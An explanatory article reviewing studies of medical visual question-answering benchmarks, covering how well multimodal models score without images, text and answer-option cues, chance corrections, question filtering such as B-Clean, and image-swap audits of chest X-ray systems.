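$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

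The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images as a percentage of its accuracy with them. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models each averaged between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist-level medical questions). Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. The reported score was above 50% for every pairing of model and benchmark, which means that images added less accuracy than the models achieved without them.

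These figures sound worse than they are because the mirage score doesn't account for chance. The VQA-RAD test consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions. If a model scores 80% with images and flips a coin without them, its mirage score is 50/80, or 62.5%. Even a model that reads every image perfectly would get a mirage score of 50% if it guessed without them. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, we should therefore expect a score "above 50%" from a model that extracts nothing from the text.

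Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both accuracies fixes this:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}.$$

For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues published how many questions each answered correctly without images, so we can apply the correction to the two medical benchmarks that have five options per question, where $c$ is 20%.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
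|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Without an image, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still keep more than half of their advantage over guessing after the correction, so the main finding still holds for them. Gemini 3 Pro keeps much less. Its uncorrected scores are also below 50%, which contradicts the claim about every pairing. The counts come from a later experiment in the same study, so the settings may have differed.

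Even a corrected score has the same weakness as text-only agreement, because a model may read the image when it has one and infer the same answer from the question when it doesn't. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that current benchmarks often can't distinguish answers based on the image from answers inferred from the question. They don't claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid.

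### Why accuracy falls when a model is told to guess

Benchmark designers could already find questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guess mode with mirage mode, using GPT-5.1. For guess mode, they added a passage to the prompt that mentioned the missing image and included the instruction "Take your best guess based on your knowledge". Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark with 30 subjects, the model did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and in guess mode in five.

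They suggest that when the model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the information in the question, for example by choosing a disease that is common at the patient's age. In mirage mode, it would answer as it does on a normal test question, and so also draw on patterns in the benchmark that it learned during training. In a side result that fits this idea, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. But the name can't explain the drop in guess mode, because the prompts for both modes included it.

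The experiment leaves other explanations open. The guess-mode prompt also asked the model to write out a reason for its answer, which could change the answer. A model that knows the image is missing might also decline to choose an option, which would count as an error. The comparison involved only one model, and Asadi and colleagues call their proposed mechanism an inference that still needs testing.

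Testing in guess mode finds fewer of the questions that a model can answer without the image than testing in mirage mode does. MicroVQA was screened for language shortcuts with a check similar to guess mode, but GPT-5.1 still answered 44% of the benchmark's questions correctly in mirage mode.

### A text-only model at the top of a chest X-ray benchmark

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well a model could score on ReXVQA, the large set of four-option chest X-ray questions, after training on the text alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's 573,000 public training questions. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

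On the held-out test set, the model outscored all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. It also beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Those radiologists may have been a few doctors still in training, because the human scores that Pal and colleagues published with ReXVQA came from three radiology residents on 200 sampled cases. The best resident scored 77.27%.

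The text of ReXVQA's questions and options contains enough information for a model to pick the right answer more often than doctors who looked at the X-rays. A high score on ReXVQA therefore can't show that a model reads X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options, and its wording patterns may be one source of the cues to the right answer.

The result is much weaker evidence about other models. MedGemma scored 83.24% on ReXVQA in Pal and colleagues' own evaluation, and it may have reached that score by reading the X-rays. The text-only model could learn the benchmark's patterns from 100,000 solved examples. Its success shows that the patterns exist, but a model without that training may not have learned them. The doctors had no such training, so comparing their scores with the model's is weak evidence of who is better at reading a chest X-ray.

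Ahmed and colleagues tested five general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 500 ReXVQA questions with and without the X-rays. The models averaged 74% with the X-ray and 61% without it, where guessing scores 25%. So models that weren't fine-tuned for this experiment also answered most of the questions correctly from the text alone. GPT-5.5 contributed little to these averages because most of its replies without images were empty.

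Other chest X-ray questions are much harder to answer from the text alone. Lotfinia and colleagues used MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model without image input, as their text-only control. It scored 55.3% on the full set of questions. On the questions that require the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, barely better than giving the same answer every time.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

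If a benchmark contains questions that don't need the image, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark in mirage mode.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it answers correctly.
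4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

Cleaning three benchmarks with three models, without the optional step, deleted about three quarters of each benchmark. The arrows show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
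| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Chance is again a problem, because a lucky guess deletes a question just as surely as a real cue does. If $n$ models guess independently among $k$ options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}.$$

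If three models guess at random on a question with five options, there is a 49% chance that at least one is right, which is enough for B-Clean to delete the question. At that rate, B-Clean would have deleted about 508 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, but it deleted 802. With yes-or-no questions, random guessing by three models would lead it to delete 87.5%.

The models' accuracies suggest that luck played a large part on MicroVQA. If certain questions were answerable from the text, the three models should tend to get the same ones right. If their correct answers were instead independent, all three would get $0.562 \times 0.551 \times 0.679$, or 21%, of the questions wrong, and B-Clean would delete the other 79%. It deleted 77%, so the models' correct answers overlapped little more than they would by chance. The models did get something from the text, since they scored well above 20% without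 images, but B-Clean can't identify the questions where that happened.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same deletion rule to their five models and ten collections, some of which are not medical. The rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% it would have flagged if all five models had guessed at random. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86.2% and 96.9%. The rule can flag fewer questions with real models than with random guessers because real models sometimes decline to answer, and because five models that give the same wrong answer count as only one guess. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the counts for both formats are not very informative. The rule also flagged 17.5% of open questions, which is more informative because free-text answers are hard to guess.

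The accuracies after cleaning are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so the model is wrong again whenever the image doesn't change its answer. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that images made it worse than guessing. Questions with a mistake in the answer key are also likely to remain after cleaning, since a sensible answer to them is marked wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these accuracies as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

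Some of the results after cleaning are good evidence that images help. Gemini 3 Pro got all 514 remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions wrong without images, but 52.3% of them right with images. Guessing a second time couldn't have produced that 52.3%, because the model scored only 37.9% without images on the full benchmark.

### The same accuracy with images, different accuracy without

Models that score almost equally with images can score very differently without them. In *PathoJev*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters on the same pathology questions, including some from PathVQA. On PathVQA's yes-or-no test questions, the smaller model scores 94.6% and the larger one 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model drops to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. The smaller model therefore keeps 27% of its advantage over guessing, and the larger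 one keeps 80%.

The larger model's result means that a model can answer at least 86% of these questions from the text alone. The smaller model's 62.1% is only what that model could get from the text without its usual input. Scores without images are therefore a minimum for how many questions can be answered from the text, and a stronger model may raise that minimum. So most of LLaVA-Med's improvement on PathVQA's closed questions after training could also have come from the text.

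The larger PathoJev model uses slides when the text can't help. The researchers paired slides from two patients with a statement that was true of only one, according to labels derived automatically from the pathology reports. Both versions of the model gave the statement a higher probability for the correct slide in about 73% of pairs. A text-only control did so in 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

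The effect of removing images also varies by benchmark. Without images, the smaller PathoJev model's score fell from 75.3% to 39.8% on the pathology questions in OmniMedVQA. On the pathology questions in MedXpertQA, its score rose from 25.6% to 28.9%, but that is a difference of only three answers out of 90.

A low score without images may only reflect a model's default answer. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested five small models without images on PMC-VQA, a set of four-option questions about figures in medical articles. Two of them, InternVL2-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell to exactly 21.9%. Both probably answered A every time, since A is the correct answer to 21.9% of the questions. The paper attributes the scores to choosing the most frequent answer position, but that position is B, with 31.9% of the answers.

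The other three models scored between 32.3% and 36.5% without images, which is above the 25% expected from guessing but only slightly more than always choosing B would have scored. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned their own model, which reached 64.9% with images. They state that it relies on image content, but they did not test it without images, so their results don't support that statement.

### Results on exam questions and newer models

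*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from questions based on two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question also has a short patient history. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 286 questions from Polish specialist exams, after sorting them by whether the answer depends mainly on the image. It tested GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

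| Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | NEJM | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | JAMA | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.6 (no reasoning) | Polish exams, mainly image | 72.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 (no reasoning) | Polish exams, other | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Polish exams, mainly image | 52.1% | 45.0% |
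| Qwen3.5-397B | Polish exams, other | 76.0% | 76.7% |

On the Polish questions, GPT-5.6 uses images roughly as we would want, gaining 29 points from the image when the answer depends on it and almost nothing otherwise. Qwen3.5 gains only seven points on the image-dependent questions. Without the image, both models still beat the 20% chance level on those questions, and GPT-5.6 reached 54.3% when it reasoned before answering. Much of this above-chance accuracy may come from legitimate medical inference, since a model can sometimes rule out options from the text alone.

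GPT-4o's large drop on NEJM may be due to refusing more often than GPT-5, rather than depending more on images. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed can't be answered without the image. Without it, GPT-5 still scored 37.7% on them. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it usually declined to answer. These refusals count as errors in the accuracy score, even though declining is the right response when the image is missing.

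Images can also lower a model's score. In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) asked models about small regions of breast cancer slides. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.1% of questions correctly with the real images and 49.4% with a blank image. Patho-R1-7B, a pathology model, scored 54.4% with the real images and 51.3% with a blank one. Ge and Qiu conclude that the models relied more on the question than on the tissue. But the seven-point difference for Qwen3-VL means the real images did change some of its answers, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

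Ge and Qiu also tested newer frontier models on 189 questions about whole breast cancer slides, giving each model a thumbnail and six close-up views. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.6%, and GPT-5.5 and two GPT-6 models scored about 58%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 67%. Ge and Qiu ran the blank-image test only on the open models, so we don't know how the frontier models would have scored without the images. Claude Opus 5.5 does seem able to recognise diseased tissue. When given single close-ups, it separated dead tissue from other tissue with an AUC of 0.97. But a whole slide has about 14,000 such close-ups, and six of them can easily miss the finding in question.

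## Which cues in the questions can replace medical knowledge?

A model that answers without the image can still use the question and, usually, a list of answer options. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part helps by running 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Random guessing would score about 22%.

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
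|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% |
| Options and image | 43.8% |
| Options and question | 54.0% |
| Options, question and image | 62.6% |

With only the options, the models score about 8 points above guessing, and adding the question raises their scores by another 24. Much of the gain from the question is expected, since a model can hardly answer well without seeing it. The image adds 14 points when the models have only the options, but 9 when they also have the question, so the text and the image give some of the same information.

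The text of a question can contain medical clues to the answer, such as a patient's history. The length of an answer option can also indicate which one is right, even though it has nothing to do with the patient.

### Six kinds of cue

The questions in this table are invented, and each contains one kind of cue.

| Cue | Question | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Length | What does this chest X-ray show? (A) Asthma (B) Pneumonia (C) Tuberculosis with cavities and enlarged lymph nodes (D) Lung cancer | C is much longer and more specific than the rest. |
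| Absolute wording | Which statement about this lung nodule is true? (A) It never grows (B) It is always benign (C) It may need a second scan (D) Only surgery can treat it | "Never", "always" and "only" make three options easy to reject. |
| Spatial words | What explains this patient's pain? (A) Acute bacterial infection (B) Stone in the left ureter (C) Chronic kidney disease (D) Benign prostate growth | Only B has a phrase of place. |
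| Clinical text | A 60-year-old has a band of painful blisters on one side of the chest. What does the photograph show? (A) Psoriasis (B) Shingles (C) Eczema (D) Ringworm | The description already fits shingles. |
| Answer position | Which organ does this scan show? (A) Liver (B) Spleen (C) Kidney (D) Pancreas | In this dataset, B is right more often than any other letter. |
| Known dataset | What is the diagnosis? (Five rare skin diseases follow.) | The model saw this question and its answer during training. |

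Exam researchers warned about the first two long before anyone gave these tests to models. Wang and colleagues point out that the same cue can be a shortcut in one question and proper evidence in another.

### What happens when the options are rewritten

To isolate the first three cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answer options while keeping the same correct answer. For length, they used questions whose correct option was the longest, and GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options until at least one was longer. For absolute wording, it replaced words such as "only" in wrong options with milder ones, keeping those options wrong. For spatial words, it mostly rephrased wrong options to resemble the correct one. Then 17 model configurations answered both versions of each question 20 times, with the image.

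| Cue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in how often models chose the rewritten wrong option (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length gap | 306 | −6.58 | +9.47 |
| Absolute or conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.50 | +4.07 |
| Spatial words and prepositions | 101 | −4.77 | +2.63 (46 questions) |

After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten options more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If accuracy had fallen because the rewriting made the questions clumsier, we would expect the extra errors to spread over all the wrong options, including the untouched ones.

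A longer option may also be more convincing for reasons other than its length, so the researchers did the reverse, shortening only the correct option and showing the models the options alone. The models chose it 6.79 points less often. In 21 cases where the text stayed the same, the rate barely changed (−0.27). This is good evidence that length, or the detail that comes with it, makes models more likely to choose an option.

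The evidence about spatial words is weaker. Only 12 of the 101 questions involved a real anatomical relation, and most of the others were about prepositions. In 55 of the 101, the edits also changed something besides the wrong options, so the last column of the table covers only the other 46.

Medical experts reviewed 150 of the rewritten questions across the three types. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight.

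Stronger models seem to depend less on length, at least among OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points after the length edits, which could be chance, while its smallest version lost 6.3. MedGemma-27B lost 9.3.

None of these three cues explains much of a benchmark's total score. The correct option was uniquely the longest in 1,664 questions, about 22% of the total, which is roughly what chance would produce. If removing the cue lowered accuracy on those questions by 6.58 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.4 points. The cue is concentrated in two benchmarks. The correct option was the longest in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's questions, where chance would give at most 20%, and in 32.1% of JAMA's, where it would give at most 25%. In MedXpertQA-MM the figure was 14.8%, so always choosing the longest option would be worse than guessing.

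Options can contain many other regularities. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to answer from the options and the benchmark's name, without the question or the image. It scored 38.1% overall and 57.8% on MedThinkVQA. A larger model that also received the question scored only 54.7% on MedThinkVQA, so the question seems to have added nothing there. But on image questions from AMBOSS, a study platform for doctors, accuracy was 33.0% without the question and 87.8% with it.

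### Answering from the options alone

Pokrywka and colleagues also gave models only the answer options from questions in the Polish specialist exams. On 480 questions that never had an image, GPT-5.6 chose the right option 42.9% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Performance was similar on questions that normally come with an image.

Medical knowledge, rather than a quirk of test writing, can be what lets someone answer from the options alone. One exam question shows a head scan and asks which statement about the condition is false. Four of the statements fit bleeding between the skull and the dura, the membrane beneath it. The fifth describes torn veins below the dura, which cause a different kind of bleed. Anyone who knows this can find the odd one out without reading the question or seeing the patient's scan.

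The Polish study also compared removing the question with removing the image, keeping the answer options in both cases. Removing the question hurt performance more for every model except those in one weak family. The researchers conclude that models rely more on text than on visual evidence.

I don't think the comparison fairly tests how much the image helps. When the researchers removed the image, they didn't tell the model, as in mirage mode. When they removed the question, they told the model that the question was missing and that it had only the answer options, even in runs where an image was attached. A model that followed the prompt would have had reason to ignore the image. Without the question, a model also doesn't know what to look for in the image.

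### Changing the order and choice of options

Gu and colleagues ran several tests on the 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed can't be answered without the image. In one, they shuffled the options. In another, they replaced between one and all four of the wrong options with options from other questions. Their 2025 preprint reports the accuracies. Topol (2026), a co-author, announced in June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published the stress tests.

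| Model | No image | No image, shuffled | No image, all wrong options replaced | Image | Image, shuffled | Image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% | 85.1% |
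| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 84.0% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop after shuffling as a sign that models without an image rely on the position of the answer, but the evidence is thin. After the shuffle, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image, but eight more with it. The researchers suggest that such gains may be random variation, and the drops could be too.

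Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. Without the image, four of the five models fell to about the level of guessing once all four wrong options were replaced, while the fifth, GPT-4o, mostly refused to answer. If the four models had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct in NEJM's quiz, they should still have done better than guessing. The cue therefore seems to lie in how the original five options relate to each other. For example, if a writer picks wrong options that each resemble the right one, the right answer will be the option that has most in common with the others. A model could also have memorised the original set of options along with its answer.

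With the image, accuracy rose to between 84% and 93%, because options from unrelated questions are easy to rule out. A model shown a photograph of a rash can exclude four heart diseases without knowing much about skin disease. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can make the diagnosis when the wrong options are implausible.

In another variant, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose by about five points. They take this to mean that models eliminate options instead of admitting uncertainty. But ruling out one of five options would help someone guessing at random just as much, raising their chance of being right from 20% to 25%.

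### Does the model remember the question?

NEJM's quiz questions are public, so a model may have seen them with their answers. Gu and colleagues took 40 of them and replaced each image with one that fits a wrong option, so that option became correct and a remembered answer would be wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

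The researchers interpret the drops as reliance on learned pairings between images and answers. I think the result counts at least as much in the models' favour. GPT-5 originally chose a wrong option on only 16.7% of the questions. If the new images had not affected its answers, it could have scored at most about 17% on the new correct options, but it scored 51.7%. So it switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions.

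Memory may still explain part of the drop. The new images may also have been harder, as the researchers acknowledge. Repeating the test with unpublished questions would help separate these two explanations.

Pokrywka and colleagues checked for memorised questions more directly by asking models to pick the original wording of an exam question from a set of paraphrases. They judged the contamination negligible, although their upper estimates for the image questions ranged from 11% to 29%. They checked one model from each family, but not GPT-5.6, which did best from the options alone.

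### When the question names the instrument

A single noun in a question can also give away the answer. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,933 frames from videos of gallbladder operations and pairs each original question with a less-biased version that has the same image and correct answer. One original question is "What action is the bipolar performing?" The bipolar is a forceps that seals tissue with an electric current, so its name suggests the answer. The less-biased version calls it a tool and identifies it by a red box, an arrow, its position in the frame or the hand that holds it.

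Five models trained on the original questions were 3.7 to 8.0 points less accurate on the less-biased questions than on the originals. Before this training, the differences were smaller for the four models tested, ranging from a drop of 3.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The models seem to have learned most of their dependence on the names from the training questions.

The drop reflects more than reliance on shortcuts. Removing the name makes the question harder, because a model has to recognise the instrument before it can work out what the instrument is doing. The wording is also unfamiliar to a model trained only on the original questions, and rewording alone can greatly reduce the performance of surgical models.

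Running a model without images avoids both problems because it keeps the original wording. Shin and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision, one of the trained models.

| Type of question | Original, with image | Original, no image | Less-biased, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the instrument doing? | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| What is it acting on? | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

On both types, the model did better with the instrument's name and no image than with the image and no name. The reverse was true for questions about where one structure lies relative to another, where the model scored 20.3 on the less-biased questions with the image and 11.1 on the original questions without it. Both scores are low.

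Identifying the tool by the hand that holds it caused the smallest drop. Shin and colleagues suggest that this description encourages models to use the visual context. But the hand could itself be a cue, since surgeons may tend to hold certain instruments in a certain hand. In some of Shin and colleagues' examples, removing the mention of the hand lowered the model's accuracy.

### Why a score of 5% is too low

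Wang and colleagues then built a benchmark with fewer cues, which they also call MedQA-MM. They started with 4,432 questions from MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health and medicine part of MMMU. They scored the questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, then repaired or removed those with shortcuts, which left 1,000 questions.

They also removed questions in which an implant, tube or other treatment device revealed the answer. They confirmed only nine such questions among 1,347 candidates across the six original benchmarks. Erasing the arrows and circles drawn on 200 images lowered accuracy by only about one point on average.

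On the new benchmark, the models scored 5.2% when given the question and options, 12.3% with the options alone, 28.5% with the options and image, and 26.6% with all three. Guessing would score at least 20%. Removing cues leaves a model to guess, which can lower its accuracy without the image to about 20% but not to 5%.

The other 15 points probably come from how the researchers selected the questions. If they favoured questions that models get wrong without the image, scores would fall below chance, as they did with B-Clean. For example, a model that repeats its earlier wrong answer on three quarters of the questions and guesses among five options on the rest would score 5% on average. Refusals probably explain little of the drop, since only about 2% of outputs in the main experiment had no readable answer.

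The 5.2% is therefore not evidence that the questions are free of cues. A fairer test would use a model that played no part in the selection. If the cues are gone, that model should score about 20% without the image.

The 26.6% accuracy with all the inputs is also hard to interpret. Adding the image seems to raise accuracy by 21 points, but a model that just made a new guess when it received an image would gain about 15 of those points. Some of the remaining errors may also come from flawed questions or data. When medical experts sorted 70 of these errors by main cause, such flaws accounted for the largest group (29). As with B-Clean, the selection is likely to keep such questions.

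### Doctors use the history too

An obvious reply to much of this is that doctors also use the text. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough will read the X-ray differently, and nobody calls that a shortcut. Let $D$ be a disease, $H$ the patient's history and $I$ the image. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the disease given both are

$$\frac{P(D \mid H, I)}{P(\neg D \mid H, I)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(\neg D \mid H)} \times \frac{P(I \mid D, H)}{P(I \mid \neg D, H)}.$$

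The first factor on the right of the equation is what the history contributes, and the second is what the image adds. A good doctor uses both. The equation leaves out an option's length, position and absolute wording because they are not facts about the patient, so the reply doesn't justify a model's use of them. These cues are also unavailable in practice, where doctors aren't given a list of five options.

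The reply works when the text contains facts that a doctor would have at that point and the test is meant to measure diagnosis as a whole. In the invented shingles question, a model that recognises the disease from the description has used medical knowledge. The same is partly true of the surgical questions. Knowing what bipolar forceps are for is surgical knowledge, but it doesn't show what the surgeon is doing with them in this frame.

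The reply fails when people use the score as evidence that a model can read images, because a correct answer based on $H$ alone gives no information about the second factor. Exam histories may also be more revealing than real ones, because exam writers already know the diagnosis and can choose which details to include.

In 302 questions, Wang and colleagues removed or generalised details that seemed unnecessary for the answer, such as the patient's occupation, housing or ethnicity. Accuracy changed by only about 0.4 points on average, so the models' large gain from the question text probably comes mostly from other parts, such as symptoms and test results.

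It is often unclear whether the history justifies the answer. Pokrywka and colleagues judged that 131 of their 286 image questions need both the text and the image, and that another 15 need only the text. GPT-5.6 answered 82% of these 146 questions correctly without the image. Even if it got all 15 text-only questions right, it must have answered at least 105 of the other 131 correctly. Either many of those questions don't need the image, or the answer options helped, or the model made good guesses from the history.

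It is easiest to tell whether a model relies on the history or the image when the two support different answers. Suppose a patient's history makes pneumonia 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), but the X-ray is clear. If a clear X-ray is ten times as common in such patients without pneumonia as in those with it, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. A doctor who used both would lean towards No, while a model that relied on the history alone would still answer Yes.

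## Does the answer change when another patient's image is shown?

Researchers can also keep the question and swap in another patient's X-ray. This avoids the main weakness of removing the image, which is that accuracy then depends on the model's default answer.

Lotfinia and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their audit of eight chest X-ray systems. They asked whether each of 1,852 X-rays showed a given finding, then repeated the questions with grey noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray. Four of the five multimodal systems answered No every time the X-ray was replaced. No is a sensible answer about a cat, but it was scored as correct only for the 750 questions where the original X-ray lacked the finding, so these systems scored about 40%. The same answers would have scored 0% if every original X-ray had shown the finding and 100% if none had, in which case replacing the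 X-rays would have appeared to improve accuracy.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 questions from an Italian medical exam with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell by 27.9% for GPT-4o and by 2.4% to 8.5% for three other models. This difference is hard to interpret because GPT-4o may have depended more on the images, or it may just have responded differently to a blank one.

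A grey image and a swapped image can give conflicting results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from PathVQA. The model scored 62% with the right image, 48% with a grey one and 62% with a random image from the same benchmark. The grey-image result suggests that seeing the slide adds 14 points, while the swap result suggests that any slide works equally well. With only 100 questions, the swap result is uncertain by about 12 points either way. On PMC-VQA, a random swap reduced the same model's score from 50% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, so it does use some images.

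Random swaps also have a weakness, because the right answer often stays the same. If a share $p$ of patients have the finding, a reader who is always right changes their answer only when exactly one of the two patients has it, which happens in $2p(1-p)$ of random swaps. That is 50% if half the patients have the finding, but only 25.5% if 15% do. In the random swaps by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma-4B changed more of its answers than MedGemma-27B, but we can't say which rate is better without knowing how often the finding's status changed.

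### Choosing the new X-ray by its label

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this by choosing the new X-ray according to its label. They replace each X-ray twice, both times with one from a different patient. In the same-label swap, the new X-ray matches the original on the finding in question, so the answer should stay the same. In the opposite-label swap, it differs on that finding, so the answer should change. For example, if the original shows a pneumothorax, the same-label replacement also shows one and the opposite-label replacement doesn't.

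Three measures summarise the results. The first two count only questions that the system answered correctly with the original X-ray:

- UAR (unrelated-image answer rate) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- OFR (opposite-label flip rate) is the percentage of correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap.
- SSP (swap specificity premium) combines them:

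$$\mathrm{SSP} = \mathrm{OFR} - (100 - \mathrm{UAR}).$$

The term in brackets is the percentage of correct answers that change when the finding's status stays the same. Subtracting it removes the changes that a system would make for any new X-ray. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, keeps 77.7% of its correct answers under the same-label swap and changes 53.6% under the opposite-label swap, so its SSP is $53.6 - 22.3 = 31.3$. The table compares Gemma with three imaginary readers.

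| Reader | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always says Yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 31.3 |

A system that always gives the same answer scores zero, because its answer never changes under either swap. A system that gives different answers to different questions but ignores the X-ray also scores zero. A system that answers by coin toss changes its answer often, but equally often whether or not it should.

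The first version of the audit, from June 2026, used only the same-label swap. That swap alone cannot distinguish a system that reads every image correctly from one that always says Yes, because both keep all their correct answers. The first version covered nine systems and classified five as using the image, so summaries of it give different figures from the October 2026 revision.

SSP is closely related to ordinary accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, a system that answered correctly for the original X-ray is also correct for the replacement if it changes its answer after an opposite-label swap or keeps it after a same-label swap. UAR and OFR are therefore accuracies on the two sets of replacement X-rays. Gemma-4 averages 65.7% across the two, and doubling its margin over 50% gives its SSP of 31.3. The swaps in effect create a new test that pairs each question with one X-ray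 that shows the finding and one that doesn't, so the wording can't help a system tell them apart.

### Which systems follow the label?

The main question set has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays of 1,608 patients, all from MIMIC-CXR. It has three parts:

- 452 questions about findings that a radiologist has marked on the X-ray, so the answer is always Yes.
- 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers. For each of 13 labels, such as pneumonia or the presence of a medical device, there are 50 X-rays with it and 50 without. Another 100 questions ask whether a normal X-ray shows any acute abnormality.
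- 696 questions that show a sentence from a radiology report, often with an error inserted, and ask whether it describes the X-ray accurately.

The researchers classified the systems using only the first two parts, because a report sentence has no opposite label. A system "uses the image" if its SSP is reliably above zero, and "ignores the image" if it never changes a correct answer under either swap. A system that meets neither condition is "unstable". The researchers fixed this rule before running the opposite-label swap.

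On 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital, the same rule put every system in the same group as before.

| System | Group | OFR, MIMIC-CXR | UAR, CheXpert | OFR, CheXpert | SSP, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | Uses the image | 59.5 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses the image | 53.6 | 75.6 | 59.6 | 34.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses the image | 53.5 | 79.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
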